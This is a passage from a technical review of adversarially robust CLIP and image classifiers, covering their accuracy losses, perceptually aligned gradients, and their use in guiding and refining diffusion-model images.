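| Oxford Pets | Breeds of cat and dog | 93.2 | 76.1 | 91.1 | 87.1 |
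| Cars | Makes and models | 77.9 | 37.9 | 70.5 | 63.8 |
| Flowers | Species | 79.2 | 38.4 | 70.6 | 58.1 |
| FGVC | Aircraft variants | 31.8 | 11.8 | 26.7 | 22.0 |
| CIFAR10 | Ten everyday categories, in tiny images | 95.2 | 79.6 | 89.5 | 77.7 |
| EuroSAT | Types of land use, from satellites | 62.6 | 22.5 | 25.4 | 18.3 |

Robust CLIP can still distinguish broad categories, such as ships and horses, but it has much more trouble with similar ones, such as different saloon cars. TeCoA⁴ loses more than half of standard CLIP's accuracy on Cars, Flowers and aircraft, while FARE⁴ loses 18% of that accuracy on Cars, 27% on Flowers and 31% on aircraft.

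EuroSAT and CIFAR10 need a different explanation, since each has only ten fairly broad classes. Their images look unlike ImageNet's, because EuroSAT consists of satellite pictures and CIFAR10 of photographs 32 pixels wide. FARE⁴'s 18.3% on EuroSAT is not far above the 10% expected from guessing, and even the gentler FARE² loses most of standard CLIP's accuracy there.

On ImageNet, TeCoA⁴ seems to lose nothing, and TeCoA² gains 5 points, but these scores reflect the fact that both were trained on ImageNet's labels. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in PMG-AFT, which keeps the model's predicted probabilities close to the original's. PMG-AFT raised a smaller encoder's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 59.8% to 61.7%, but lowered it from 29.7% to 12.3% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that earlier classifiers tended to get wrong. ImageNet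 accuracy is therefore a poor basis for choosing a robust CLIP as a scorer.

### Blurring and overfitting

The loss of accuracy seems to have two separate causes. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for them by replacing standard CLIP's layers with those of a robust model, one after another from the input onward, and measuring accuracy after each replacement.

Most of the robustness came from the earliest layers. The first layer, which turns small squares of pixels into vectors, alone raised accuracy under attack on a set of common objects from 0 to 55.0%. Adding the attention module of the next block raised it to 80.7%. That figure looks too high, since Schlarmann and colleagues measured 64.1% for the complete FARE⁴ on a similar dataset at the same radius. The attack may have been weaker, so the order in which robustness appeared is more informative than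 the percentages.

FARE's first layer works partly as a blur. Compared with standard CLIP's, it amplifies broad shapes and damps fine patterns, and adversarial perturbations consist largely of fine patterns. The attention module after it also responds much less to the picture. Nie and colleagues compared its output for a plain white image with its output for 500 random images, and the average cosine similarity was 0.95, against 0.37 in standard CLIP. These changes could lower accuracy on cars and flowers, where the correct label may depend on the shape of a headlight or the edge of a petal, although the hybrids don't test that directly.

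Using more of the robust model's deep layers, by contrast, lowered both clean and robust accuracy on Flowers, so that part of the loss brought no protection. Nie and colleagues attribute it to overfitting on ImageNet. If they are right, some loss of detail comes with robustness itself, while the rest comes from fine-tuning on too narrow a set of images and could be avoided.

### From class names to prompts

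Zero-shot classification compares texts for one image, whereas a scorer for image generation mostly compares images for one prompt. Retrieval tests cover both directions. Wang and colleagues ran them on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions written by people, and these are the percentages of successful searches:

| Image encoder | Finding the image for a caption | Finding a caption for the image |
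|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 36.5 | 56.4 |
| TeCoA² | 32.9 | 40.3 |
| FARE² | 38.6 | 53.6 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 27.8 | 32.9 |
| FARE⁴ | 34.2 | 45.9 |

The first column is closer to what a scorer does. In that column, FARE² beats standard CLIP by 2 points and FARE⁴ trails it by about 2. TeCoA does worse in both directions, as one would expect of a model trained only on 1,000 class sentences.

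## Why do the gradients of robust models look like the thing they are asked for?

Robust CLIP is less accurate, but it has the recognisable gradients that Ganz and Elad trained CLIPAG to get. The effect first appeared in image classifiers. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) took the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel and displayed it as a picture. The picture looked like static for a standard classifier, but for an adversarially trained one it showed edges and other features of the object in the photograph, with no processing beyond rescaling and clipping.

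Tsipras and colleagues then used PGD to follow the gradient from a test photograph in the direction that raises the loss, with a much larger radius than in training so that changes could be visible. With a standard classifier, this only added noise to the photograph, but with a robust one, the photograph took on features of another class and could often pass for a member of it. Researchers now call gradients like the robust classifier's "perceptually aligned". The result also makes it less likely that robust models resist attack only because their gradients are useless to an attacker. The evidence consists of example pictures, and Tsipras and colleagues called the experiments "only exploratory".

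### Drawing with a single classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the effect to make images with no generator at all. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with an ℓ2 radius of 3. To draw an image of class y, they solved

x = argmin L(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x₀‖₂ ≤ 40

with 60 steps of PGD. The starting point x₀ is a coarse random blur, drawn from a normal distribution fitted to the photographs of that class. The radius of 40 is about 13 times the training radius, so the gradients stayed useful well beyond the distance at which training had made the classifier stable. Nothing in the training objective promises that.

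The results are mixed. The Inception Score rises when the Inception classifier assigns each image confidently to one class and the whole set covers many classes. On ImageNet the drawings scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time, and 331.9 for real photographs. On CIFAR10 they scored 7.5, below BigGAN's 9.22. Their FID on ImageNet was 36.0, far worse than BigGAN's 7.4.

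Santurkar and colleagues attributed the high score to their samples being "essentially adversarial examples", which tend to fool other networks too and so probably make Inception overconfident. CLIP guidance seems to have inflated GLIDE's CLIP scores in much the same way. The comparison with BigGAN also mixes resolutions, since their samples are 224 pixels wide and BigGAN's are 256, and BigGAN scored only 166.5 at 128 pixels. The Inception Score therefore can't show that their samples are better than BigGAN's. The randomly selected samples are better evidence that the method works, because many are easy to recognise even though the classifier labels only 45% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

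The same method could fill in missing parts of a photograph, turn a rough sketch into something like a photograph, or turn a horse into a zebra. When the classifier was trained using the ℓ∞ norm, its gradient did not reliably turn a zebra into a horse, apparently because the classifier associated "horse" with blue sky. A robust gradient shows which features the model relies on, and these can be part of the background rather than the animal.

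### Why weak features disappear

A toy problem from Tsipras and colleagues gives a first explanation. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and many features. The first feature equals y 95% of the time. The others, say 10,000 of them, are independent random numbers with mean 0.04y and standard deviation 1. Each one alone predicts the label barely better than chance, but their average has mean 0.04y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign almost always matches y.

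An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.08 moves that average from 0.04y to −0.04y, so its sign is almost always wrong. A shift of 0.08 barely affects the first feature, so a classifier that relies on it alone is right 95% of the time, attacked or not. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a standard linear classifier in this setting gets over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives 95% on both. They also proved that any classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy.

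The gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights. Standard training spreads the weight over thousands of weak features, so the gradient would look like static if the features were pixels. Under adversarial training, a weak feature with weight w adds 0.04|w| to the classifier's margin on average, but the attacker can take away 0.08|w|, so training shrinks the feature's weight to zero. The first feature adds 0.9|w| and loses the same 0.08|w|, so it keeps its weight.

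This explains why the static goes away, but it explains less well why the remainder looks like a dog. Tsipras and colleagues point out that researchers choose the radius so that people can't see the changes inside it. Training a model to ignore those changes therefore brings it closer to human vision. But that alone doesn't explain why the gradient shows a dog rather than something else people can see, such as a blue sky.

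### What training leaves undetermined

A classifier's accuracy says surprisingly little about its gradients, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed with a short argument. A classifier computes a raw score f_i(x) for each class i and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_i(x) = e^{f_i(x)} / Σ_j e^{f_j(x)}

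Adding the same function g(x) to every raw score multiplies the numerator and denominator of each softmax probability by e^{g(x)}, which cancels. The probabilities and the loss therefore stay the same for every image. But the gradient of each raw score changes from ∇f_i to ∇f_i + ∇g, and g can be any differentiable function. For example, if g(x) = v·x, where v is a photograph of a teapot, then ∇g = v, so the photograph is added to the gradient of every raw score.

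The gradient of the loss itself does not change, because the loss depends only on the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret make a separate argument for that gradient, in which they add a fine ripple a·sin(mx) to the loss. The loss changes by at most a, but its slope along each input can change by up to a·m. With a = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while the slope can change by 10.

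Strictly, this freedom remains under adversarial training, because the function g cancels on an attacked image just as it does on a clean one, and the ripple raises the worst-case loss by at most a. But adversarial training does limit the average slope of the loss. If the loss can rise by at most Δ within a distance r of an image, then its average upward slope along any straight path of length r from that image is at most Δ/r. Standard training minimizes the loss only at the images themselves, so the loss can climb steeply just beside them.

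The argument about raw scores also applies to CLIP, because a CLIP score is a raw score. TeCoA puts its 1,000 cosines through a softmax, so a change that raised them all equally would not affect its loss. Such a change would affect FARE's loss, which compares the embedding with a fixed target. This slightly favours FARE for gradients of the CLIP score.

If gradients are this free, it is odd that they have any structure at all. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier contains a hidden image model. Suppose e^{f_i(x)} is proportional to how common image x is within class i. Then, for equally common classes, the softmax is just Bayes' rule, and

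∇f_i(x) = ∇ log p(x | class i)

Following the gradient leads towards images that the model treats as typical of the class. On this view, the more closely the hidden model resembles the real distribution of images, the more meaningful the gradients look.

To test this, they trained four versions of a small ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 categories. They generated images by following each network's gradients from random starting points, then checked whether an independently trained classifier could recognise them.

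| Extra term in training | Accuracy on real images (%) | Drawings recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0 | 59.5 |
| Pushes the hidden model away from the data | 74.9 | 16.4 |
| Pulls the hidden model towards the data | 72.2 | 72.8 |
| Penalises large gradients | 76.6 | 80.1 |

The second and third rows fit the hypothesis. The last row complicates it, because a plain penalty on large gradients did best without explicitly modeling the data. None of the drawings looked realistic, and some of the recognition may come from adversarial patterns that transferred. Still, the table suggests that smoothness explains much of the result. Srinivas and Fleuret conjectured, but did not prove, that adversarial training has a similar effect to pulling the hidden model towards the data.

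### Staying among natural images

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) explain this geometrically in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* Natural images are a tiny fraction of all possible grids of pixels, and one can picture them as a thin curved sheet (a "manifold") in a space with 150,528 dimensions. From any photograph, some directions lead along the sheet to other plausible photographs, and the rest lead off it, mostly to images that look like static. If the sheet had 1,000 dimensions, a gradient pointing in a random direction would have only about 0.7% of its squared length along the sheet.

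Let P∇f be the part of the gradient that lies along the sheet. A small random step u, with variance σ² in each direction, changes the model's output by about ∇f·u. The average squared change is σ²‖∇f‖². If the step keeps only its off-sheet part, the average squared change is σ²‖∇f − P∇f‖². The ratio of the two is

‖∇f − P∇f‖² / ‖∇f‖²

which is also the share of the gradient that points off the sheet. So for small steps, a model ignores off-sheet changes exactly to the extent that its gradient lies along the sheet.

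That is close to a restatement, so the explanation depends on showing that robust models ignore off-sheet changes more than other models do. PGD training with an ℓ2 radius discourages sensitivity equally in all directions, so it doesn't explain the difference by itself. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the difference comes from the rest of the loss, because classifying real images requires some sensitivity along the sheet, where all the real images are. The model therefore keeps its sensitivity where it helps with classification, much as the toy classifier kept its first feature.

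They tested this on models made robust in several ways, measuring alignment as the similarity between a classifier's gradient and a generative model's. Alignment rose with off-sheet robustness. They also describe a regime of "excessive" robustness, so we should not expect gradients to keep improving as the training radius grows.

In the second part of their theory, Srinivas and colleagues propose that an ideal classifier's gradient highlights only the parts of a picture that bear on the label, such as the bird but not the branch. This assumes that the picture has an uninformative background that one can mask out. They concede that the distinction between informative and uninformative parts may be meaningless when there are many diverse classes, because the background then carries information too. A CLIP prompt can mention anything in the picture, so this part of the theory probably explains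 little about CLIP.

Aligned gradients do not require PGD. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) also found them under randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's answers over many copies of an image with Gaussian noise added. Unlike adversarial training, this averaging flattens a fine ripple. Averaging sin(mx) over noise with standard deviation σ multiplies it by e^{−m²σ²/2}, which is e^{−50}, or practically zero, for m = 100 and σ = 0.1.

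Aligned gradients also seem to lead to robustness. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers directly to have aligned gradients. The classifiers became significantly more robust, and more so when the alignment was better. The same objective also improved existing forms of adversarial training. The alignment is therefore unlikely to be an accidental by-product of PGD, and the results fit the geometric account, in which robustness and alignment are nearly the same property. However, a model with good-looking gradients may still fail under a determined attack.

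### Recovering images from CLIP embeddings

All of these experiments used classifiers with fixed lists of classes. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, showed that the effect carries over to CLIP. They started from a grey canvas with faint noise and optimised its pixels towards one of two targets:

feature inversion: max over x̂ of cos(φ(x̂), φ(x))

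text inversion: max over x̂ of cos(φ(x̂), ψ(t))

The goal of feature inversion is to recover a photograph x from its embedding alone. Text inversion maximises the CLIP score for a text t, with no generator to keep the image natural. Both used 500 iterations of APGD within an ℓ2 radius of 100, far larger than any perturbation used in training.

Standard CLIP returned noise in both cases. With the robust encoders, feature inversion recovered the subjects, colours and layout of the original photographs, and even small details such as written words. It did so from an embedding of only 640 numbers, while the image has 150,528. Different starting noise gave slightly shifted or mirrored versions of the same scene.

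Croce and colleagues also used several models to compare 100 everyday photographs with their reconstructions. One was DINO, an image encoder trained without text. They also used FARE to make a robust version of DINO. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and the reconstruction.

| Reconstruction made with | Judge: standard CLIP | TeCoA | FARE | DINO | Robust DINO |
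|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| TeCoA | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| FARE | 0.70 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| DINO | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Robust DINO | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

Each model gives its own reconstructions nearly perfect scores, which only shows that the optimiser worked. Standard CLIP scores its own reconstruction, which is noise, at 0.99 and FARE's recognisable picture at 0.70, so it ranks them the wrong way round. DINO is the most useful model for comparing the CLIP reconstructions because it isn't derived from CLIP. It scores the noise at 0.07 and the two robust CLIP reconstructions at 0.49 and 0.43.

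The cosines are hard to interpret on their own, because the comparison has no baseline for pairs of unrelated photographs. TeCoA may give a value near 0.64 to any two pictures, so its 0.64 for standard CLIP's noise may not be as high as it looks. Comparing values within a column is safer, and with both robust CLIP judges the noise scores well below the robust CLIP reconstructions.

Text inversion with the robust encoders produced clearly recognisable features of the prompt, including famous paintings and public figures, but the images looked less realistic than those from feature inversion. Croce and colleagues suspect this is because CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of its embedding space, which is known as the "modality gap". Feature inversion uses the embedding of a real photograph as its target, so at least one natural image reaches a cosine of 1. The target in text inversion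 is a text embedding, and real photographs rarely score much above 0.4 against their captions. Optimising an image beyond that level therefore takes it outside the range where natural images lie.

Standard CLIP also gave interpretable pictures when Croce and colleagues optimised 32 randomly altered views of the image together, following the set-up Ganz and Elad had used for CLIPAG. These pictures had much more fine-grained noise than those from the robust encoders. Averaging over views probably works somewhat like randomised smoothing, and Frans and colleagues had relied on it to get usable drawings in 2021. It provides part of the benefit of a robust encoder without retraining CLIP, but requires evaluating many views per step.

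### Recognisable is not the same as correct

In theory, a classifier that guides a diffusion model, as a robust one does in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022), should supply one particular gradient. By Bayes' rule,

∇ log p(x | c) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(c | x)

where c is the class or caption. The diffusion model already supplies the first term on the right, which pulls the image towards natural images in general. The classifier should supply the second, which is the gradient of the true probability that x shows c. A gradient can look meaningful without being close to that. It could, for instance, contain a good deal of the first term, and the measure of alignment that Srinivas and colleagues used would reward it for doing so.

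In the toy problem with 10,000 weak features, one can work out the right answer exactly. The true log-odds that y is +1 are

2.94·x₁ + 0.08·(x₂ + … + x₁₀,₀₀₁)

so the true gradient spreads over all the weak features. The standard classifier's gradient looks like static, but it includes the evidence that makes near-perfect accuracy possible. The robust classifier's tidy gradient leaves that evidence out.

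This seems to contradict Srinivas and colleagues, whose ideal classifier has aligned gradients, but the two accounts rest on different assumptions. In the toy problem, every feature carries a little information and noise fills every direction, so the data don't lie near a thin sheet. Photographs probably fall somewhere between the two cases. Robust CLIP loses accuracy on car models and flower species, which suggests that its training discards some real evidence along with the noise.

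Santurkar and colleagues shrank photographs to an eighth of their width, then used a robust classifier's gradient to restore the detail. The results looked much sharper than ordinary interpolation, but they were only slightly closer to the original photographs on PSNR, which measures how closely the pixels match (21.53 decibels versus 21.30). PSNR heavily penalizes fine detail that is slightly out of place, but a gain that small suggests that much of the new detail was plausible but inaccurate.

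## Does guidance by a robust classifier improve diffusion samples?

Santurkar and colleagues' images were recognisable but mostly unrealistic, because only the classifier shaped them. A diffusion model strongly favours natural images, so the classifier only has to guide it towards the right class. On ImageNet, diffusion models produced slightly better images when guided by robust classifiers than by a standard one, according to both FID and human judges. That standard classifier had been trained to handle noise. Robust classifiers have a clearer advantage over classifiers without that training, such as standard CLIP.

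### How a classifier steers the denoising

Dhariwal and Nichol introduced classifier guidance in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021). Like CLIP guidance, it shifts the diffusion model's mean μ for the next image, but it follows a different gradient. A classifier takes the current image x_t and estimates the probability that it shows the requested class y, and the gradient is that of the log of this probability:

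μ̂ = μ + s·Σ·∇ log p(y | x_t, t)

Guided sampling produces images roughly in proportion to p(x_t)·p(y | x_t)^s, where p(x_t) is the probability of the image under the diffusion model, p(y | x_t) is the classifier's probability for class y, and s is the guidance scale. Suppose two images are equally likely under the diffusion model, and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 for "goldfish". The first image is then about three times as likely to be sampled with s = 1, and about nine times as likely with s = 2. A higher scale therefore gives more typical goldfish but less variety.

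The classifier also has to cope with images that are mostly noise. In a diffusion run,

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

where x₀ is a clean image, ε is random noise, and α_t rises from 0 at the start of generation to 1 at the end. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) tested classifiers trained only on clean pictures of faces and sports balls, and found that they lose a lot of accuracy under noise and give unstable gradients. (The paper uses "robust" for classifiers trained on noise, with no adversarial training involved.) Dhariwal and Nichol instead trained a classifier on noisy images from every stage of the process, and gave it t as a second input so that it knows how much noise to expect.

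### Adversarial training on noisy images

In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad kept this classifier's architecture but trained it adversarially from scratch. An ordinary robust classifier would not have worked, since it has only seen clean photographs and attacked ones. Each training step went as follows:

1. Take an ImageNet photograph at 128 × 128 pixels, pick a random timestep t, and mix in the corresponding amount of noise.
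2. Run PGD on the noisy image to make the classifier miss the correct label, with at most 7 steps of length 0.083 and a total ℓ2 radius of 0.5.
3. Stop the attack as soon as the classifier gets the label wrong.
4. Update the classifier to give the correct label for the resulting image.

A 128 × 128 colour image has 49,152 values, so when α_t is 0.5 the noise has a Euclidean length of about 157, over 300 times the attack radius. But the noise points in a random direction, while PGD searches for the most harmful one.

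Early stopping keeps the task learnable. An untrained classifier gets nearly every image wrong, so PGD stops before taking a step, and the classifier at first learns from noisy images without adversarial changes. As it improves, PGD needs more steps to fool it, so the training gets harder at about the pace the classifier can manage. If the full attack ran from the beginning, the combination of heavy noise and adversarial changes could easily make the task too hard to learn. Early stopping presumably also means that PGD rarely runs at the noisiest timesteps, where almost nothing of the photograph remains and even a well-trained classifier is usually wrong.

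Kawar and colleagues trained their classifier on two GPUs for 240,000 steps with batches of 128 images, or about 24 passes over ImageNet. Its gradients showed the objects in photographs more clearly and with much less noise than those of Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier.

They also argued that adversarial training removes the freedom that Srinivas and Fleuret found in the gradients of raw scores. That freedom remains, but it doesn't affect guidance, because adding the same quantity to every raw score doesn't change log p(y | x_t, t). A better reason to expect improved guidance is that adversarial training limits how steeply the loss can rise near an image.

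### A small gain on ImageNet

Kawar and colleagues generated 50,000 images, 50 for each ImageNet class, using 250 denoising steps per image. All three runs used the same diffusion model, which already takes the class label as an input. They tried several guidance scales for the robust classifier and chose s = 1. For the standard classifier they used s = 0.5, which Dhariwal and Nichol had found best.

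| | No guidance | Standard classifier, s = 0.5 | Robust classifier, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 5.91 | 2.97 | 2.85 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Precision measures fidelity as the share of generated images that fall within the region that real images occupy in a network's feature space. Recall measures variety as the share of real images that fall within the region that generated images occupy.

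Standard guidance lowers FID by 2.94, and making the classifier robust lowers it by another 0.12, or 4%. There are no error bars or repeated training runs, so it is hard to say how much of that 4% would be reproduced. A smaller experiment on CIFAR10 also favors robust guidance, but by even less. The unguided model had an FID of 7.67, compared with 7.62 for the best standard guidance and 7.58 for the best robust guidance. Kawar and colleagues also tried 15 combinations of attack radius and number of PGD steps on this dataset, all at a guidance scale of 0.25. The resulting FIDs ranged from 7.60 to 7.67, while the standard classifier scored 7.65 at that scale, so a poor choice of attack settings could erase the gain.

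The loss of variety looks like a cost of robustness, but most of it comes from the higher guidance scale. Kawar and colleagues also measured both classifiers at equal scales:

| Scale s | Standard: precision | Standard: recall | Robust: precision | Robust: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
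| 4 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.39 |

At every scale, the robust classifier matches or beats the standard one on both measures. Some of these gaps are too small to mean much, since the standard classifier's precision at s = 0.5 itself differs by 0.01 between this comparison (0.77) and the main one (0.78). The consistency across all five scales is more persuasive than any single gap, and is probably better evidence for robust guidance than the FID result.

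Kawar and colleagues note that s = 1 fits theoretical work in which other scales do not generally give a valid probability distribution. That support is weaker than it sounds, because their diffusion model is already conditioned on the class. Ho and Salimans (2022) point out in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that guiding such a model with weight w should in theory give the same result as guiding an unconditional one with weight w + 1, so s = 1 here corresponds to squaring the classifier's probability. A perfect conditional model would need no guidance, and guidance at any scale deliberately trades variety for typical, recognisable images.

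### What the judges preferred

For the human survey, Kawar and colleagues chose 200 classes at random and generated two images for each from the same starting noise, one guided by the robust classifier and one by the standard classifier. Judges saw the class name and chose the image that was "more realistic, and more aligned to the description", or answered that the two were the same. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier and 32.4% the standard one. Excluding ties, 55% favoured the robust classifier.

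Each pair had between 19 and 36 judges. The robust classifier's image won more votes in 61.5% of pairs and the standard classifier's in 31.5%. A split this large across 200 pairs is very unlikely to be due to chance. Where the standard classifier did better, its images mostly had better lighting, colour saturation or focus.

The survey doesn't separate the effect of robustness from that of guidance strength, because the robust classifier again ran at twice the scale of the standard one. Stronger guidance makes images more typical of their class, and judges may have preferred that regardless of how the classifier was trained. A third set of images, from the standard classifier at s = 1, would have settled this. The survey question also combines realism and match to the class, so a preference could reflect either.

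### The missing comparison with classifier-free guidance

Kawar and colleagues discuss classifier-free guidance, the usual method today, but do not compare their method with it. Ho and Salimans developed classifier-free guidance partly to avoid training a separate classifier on noisy images. They also worried that following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack, and so might improve classifier-based metrics such as FID without improving the images. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) calls the classifier's term in the update the "adversarial gradient". Ho and Salimans found that classifier-free guidance gave a similar trade-off between FID and Inception Score without using a classifier gradient.

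Ho and Salimans describe classifier-free guidance as inspired by an implicit classifier, p(y | x_t) ∝ p(x_t | y) / p(x_t), obtained by comparing the diffusion model's predictions with and without the class label. It competes with guidance by a robust classifier because both are ways to avoid the unreliable gradients of a standard classifier. Kawar and colleagues' results show that a robust classifier modestly improves classifier guidance, but they don't establish whether someone building a generator today should prefer it to classifier-free guidance.

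An outside classifier still has advantages. Kawar and colleagues point out that users can add new classes without retraining the diffusion model and ask for several classes in one image by following the gradients for all of them. They suggested applying their approach to CLIP as future work, and robust CLIP would in principle extend this guidance to any caption.

### Refining finished images

A robust classifier can also improve an image after the generator has finished. Ganz and Elad (2021), in *BIGRoC*, ran PGD on generated images to raise the probability of the intended class, while keeping each image within a fixed ℓ2 distance of the original. Unlike an ordinary attack, this makes a picture of a goldfish easier to recognise as a goldfish. The method needs neither access to the generator nor a classifier trained on noisy images, so they could use a public ResNet-50 with standard adversarial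 training.

If the generator had no class label, the classifier first had to predict one. Its predictions were biased towards some classes, so Ganz and Elad added a constant to each class's raw score to even them out. They chose the ℓ2 norm because it lets refinement concentrate its changes on particular parts of the image. With the ℓ∞ norm, refinement altered the whole structure of the images and made them look unnatural.

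On 50,000 images from Dhariwal and Nichol's guided diffusion model at 128 × 128, they compared three classifiers in the same procedure:

| Classifier used for refinement | FID |
|---|---|
| No refinement | 2.97 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 3.19 |
| The noise-trained classifier that had guided the generation | 2.77 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 2.53 |

The standard classifier made the images worse and the robust one made them clearly better. The noise-trained classifier came in between, but the comparison may understate how much it can help, since it had already guided the generation of these images. The robust classifier improved FID by 0.44, more than three times the improvement Kawar and colleagues got by using a robust classifier during generation. Both started from an FID of 2.97.

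Guidance by a standard classifier can also help. With a much weaker generator on CIFAR10, it lowered FID from 22.32 to 19.71. Robust classifiers lowered it further, to between 18.79 and 15.87, with better results as their training radius grew from 0.25 to 1. Better generators generally gained less. Refinement lowered the FID of a simple class-conditional generator on CIFAR10 from 29.26 to 8.89, but that of BigGAN on 256 × 256 ImageNet images only from 7.03 to 6.84. For the guided diffusion model, the improvement was about 15% at 128 × 128 and 8% at 256 × 256. Kawar and colleagues' result may therefore not extend beyond the one ImageNet resolution they tested.

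In a survey on 100 diffusion images, 56% of 1,038 answers favoured the refined version and 19% the original, a much stronger preference than in Kawar and colleagues' survey. Ganz and Elad observe that refinement mostly affects edges and textures, making images sharper and increasing contrast. An ordinary sharpening filter can have a similar effect, and the survey didn't include one, so some of this preference may have little to do with what the classifier learned about object classes. Sharpening would probably not explain the FID results, where the standard classifier worsened the scores under the same procedure.

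A later paper, *Enhancing Consistency-Based Image Generation via Adversarialy-Trained Classification and Energy-Based Discrimination* (2024), applies the same idea to consistency models, which generate an image in one or a few steps.

### Why noise training already helps

Kawar and colleagues' gain may be small because noise training had already removed much of the problem. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, studied guidance by classifiers trained only on clean images. This "training-free" approach first estimates the clean image by subtracting the predicted noise,

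x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √α_t

where ε_θ is the diffusion model's noise prediction. The classifier then scores this estimate, and its gradient passes back through the diffusion model to x_t. Anyone can therefore use an off-the-shelf network as a guide.

The gradients are less trustworthy, though. In one run with the target "indigo bird", the classifier's loss fell to a low level even though the guidance had failed. Shen and colleagues attribute such failures to adversarial gradients, and they proved a result that helps explain why noise-trained classifiers suffer less. If a loss lies between 0 and C, then averaging it over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ gives a function whose slope is at most

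C·√(2/π) / σ

For a loss between 0 and 1, the slope cannot exceed 1.6 when σ = 0.5, or 80 when σ = 0.01, however jagged the original function is. A classifier trained on noisy images learns something close to this average, so it should be smooth early in generation and less smooth near the end, when little noise remains and fine detail forms. If adversarial training adds anything, it probably adds most in those last steps, though Kawar and colleagues did not test the timesteps separately.

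Shen and colleagues illustrated the difference by following each classifier's gradient for 1,000 steps from a random background, without a diffusion model. The noise-trained classifier and an adversarially trained one both produced images resembling the target bird, but an off-the-shelf ResNet-50 did not. The ResNet-50 produced the bird's colours and shape when they averaged its gradient over ten random alterations of the image, such as shifts, resizing and colour changes.

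Shen and colleagues then combined this averaging with a new rule for choosing the step size, and guided an ImageNet diffusion model with standard CLIP. The resulting images had an average CLIP score of 27.7 (on a scale multiplied by 100), compared with 25.9 for the best earlier method. They scored the images with a larger CLIP model to reduce the chance of rewarding adversarial ones. GLIDE's results suggest that two CLIP models may share some weaknesses, so the score is only moderately good evidence. Because the experiment changed both the averaging and the step-size rule, it's also hard to tell how much the averaging contributed. Shen and colleagues concluded that one can't fully eliminate adversarial gradients without training.

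### Mixing a robust gradient with a standard one

Robust classifiers are less accurate, so it would be useful to combine their gradients with the accuracy of a standard classifier. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) did this in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* to explain classifiers' decisions. They wanted to show, for example, the smallest change to a photograph of a chimpanzee that would make a classifier label it a gorilla. Their method adds noise to the photograph up to the halfway point of a diffusion process, then denoises it with guidance towards the new class and a penalty for moving far from the original.

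Guidance by a standard classifier hardly changed the picture, even though the classifier was highly confident in the new class and received a denoised estimate at each step. Augustin and colleagues therefore brought in a robust classifier. Let v be the standard classifier's gradient and w the robust one's. If the angle between them is at most 30°, the method uses w. Otherwise it turns w towards v until the angle is exactly 30°, which gives the direction

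u = cos(30°) · v/‖v‖ + sin(30°) · w⊥/‖w⊥‖

where w⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to v. For a small enough step, moving along u always raises the standard classifier's confidence, because the angle to its gradient is well below 90°. A quarter of u's squared length comes from w⊥, and in the examples this was enough to turn an invisible attack into a recognisable change of class.

The technique attracted criticism because the robust classifier seems to cause much of the visible change. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) measured the angle between the two gradients for 100 images over 100 timesteps and found that it exceeded 60° in 97.73% of cases, so the method nearly always has to turn w. Large angles alone are unsurprising, since two unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*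 (2023) ran a more telling test by using the method to "explain" a classifier with random weights. The method still produced meaningful changes, which can only have come from the robust classifier or the diffusion model.

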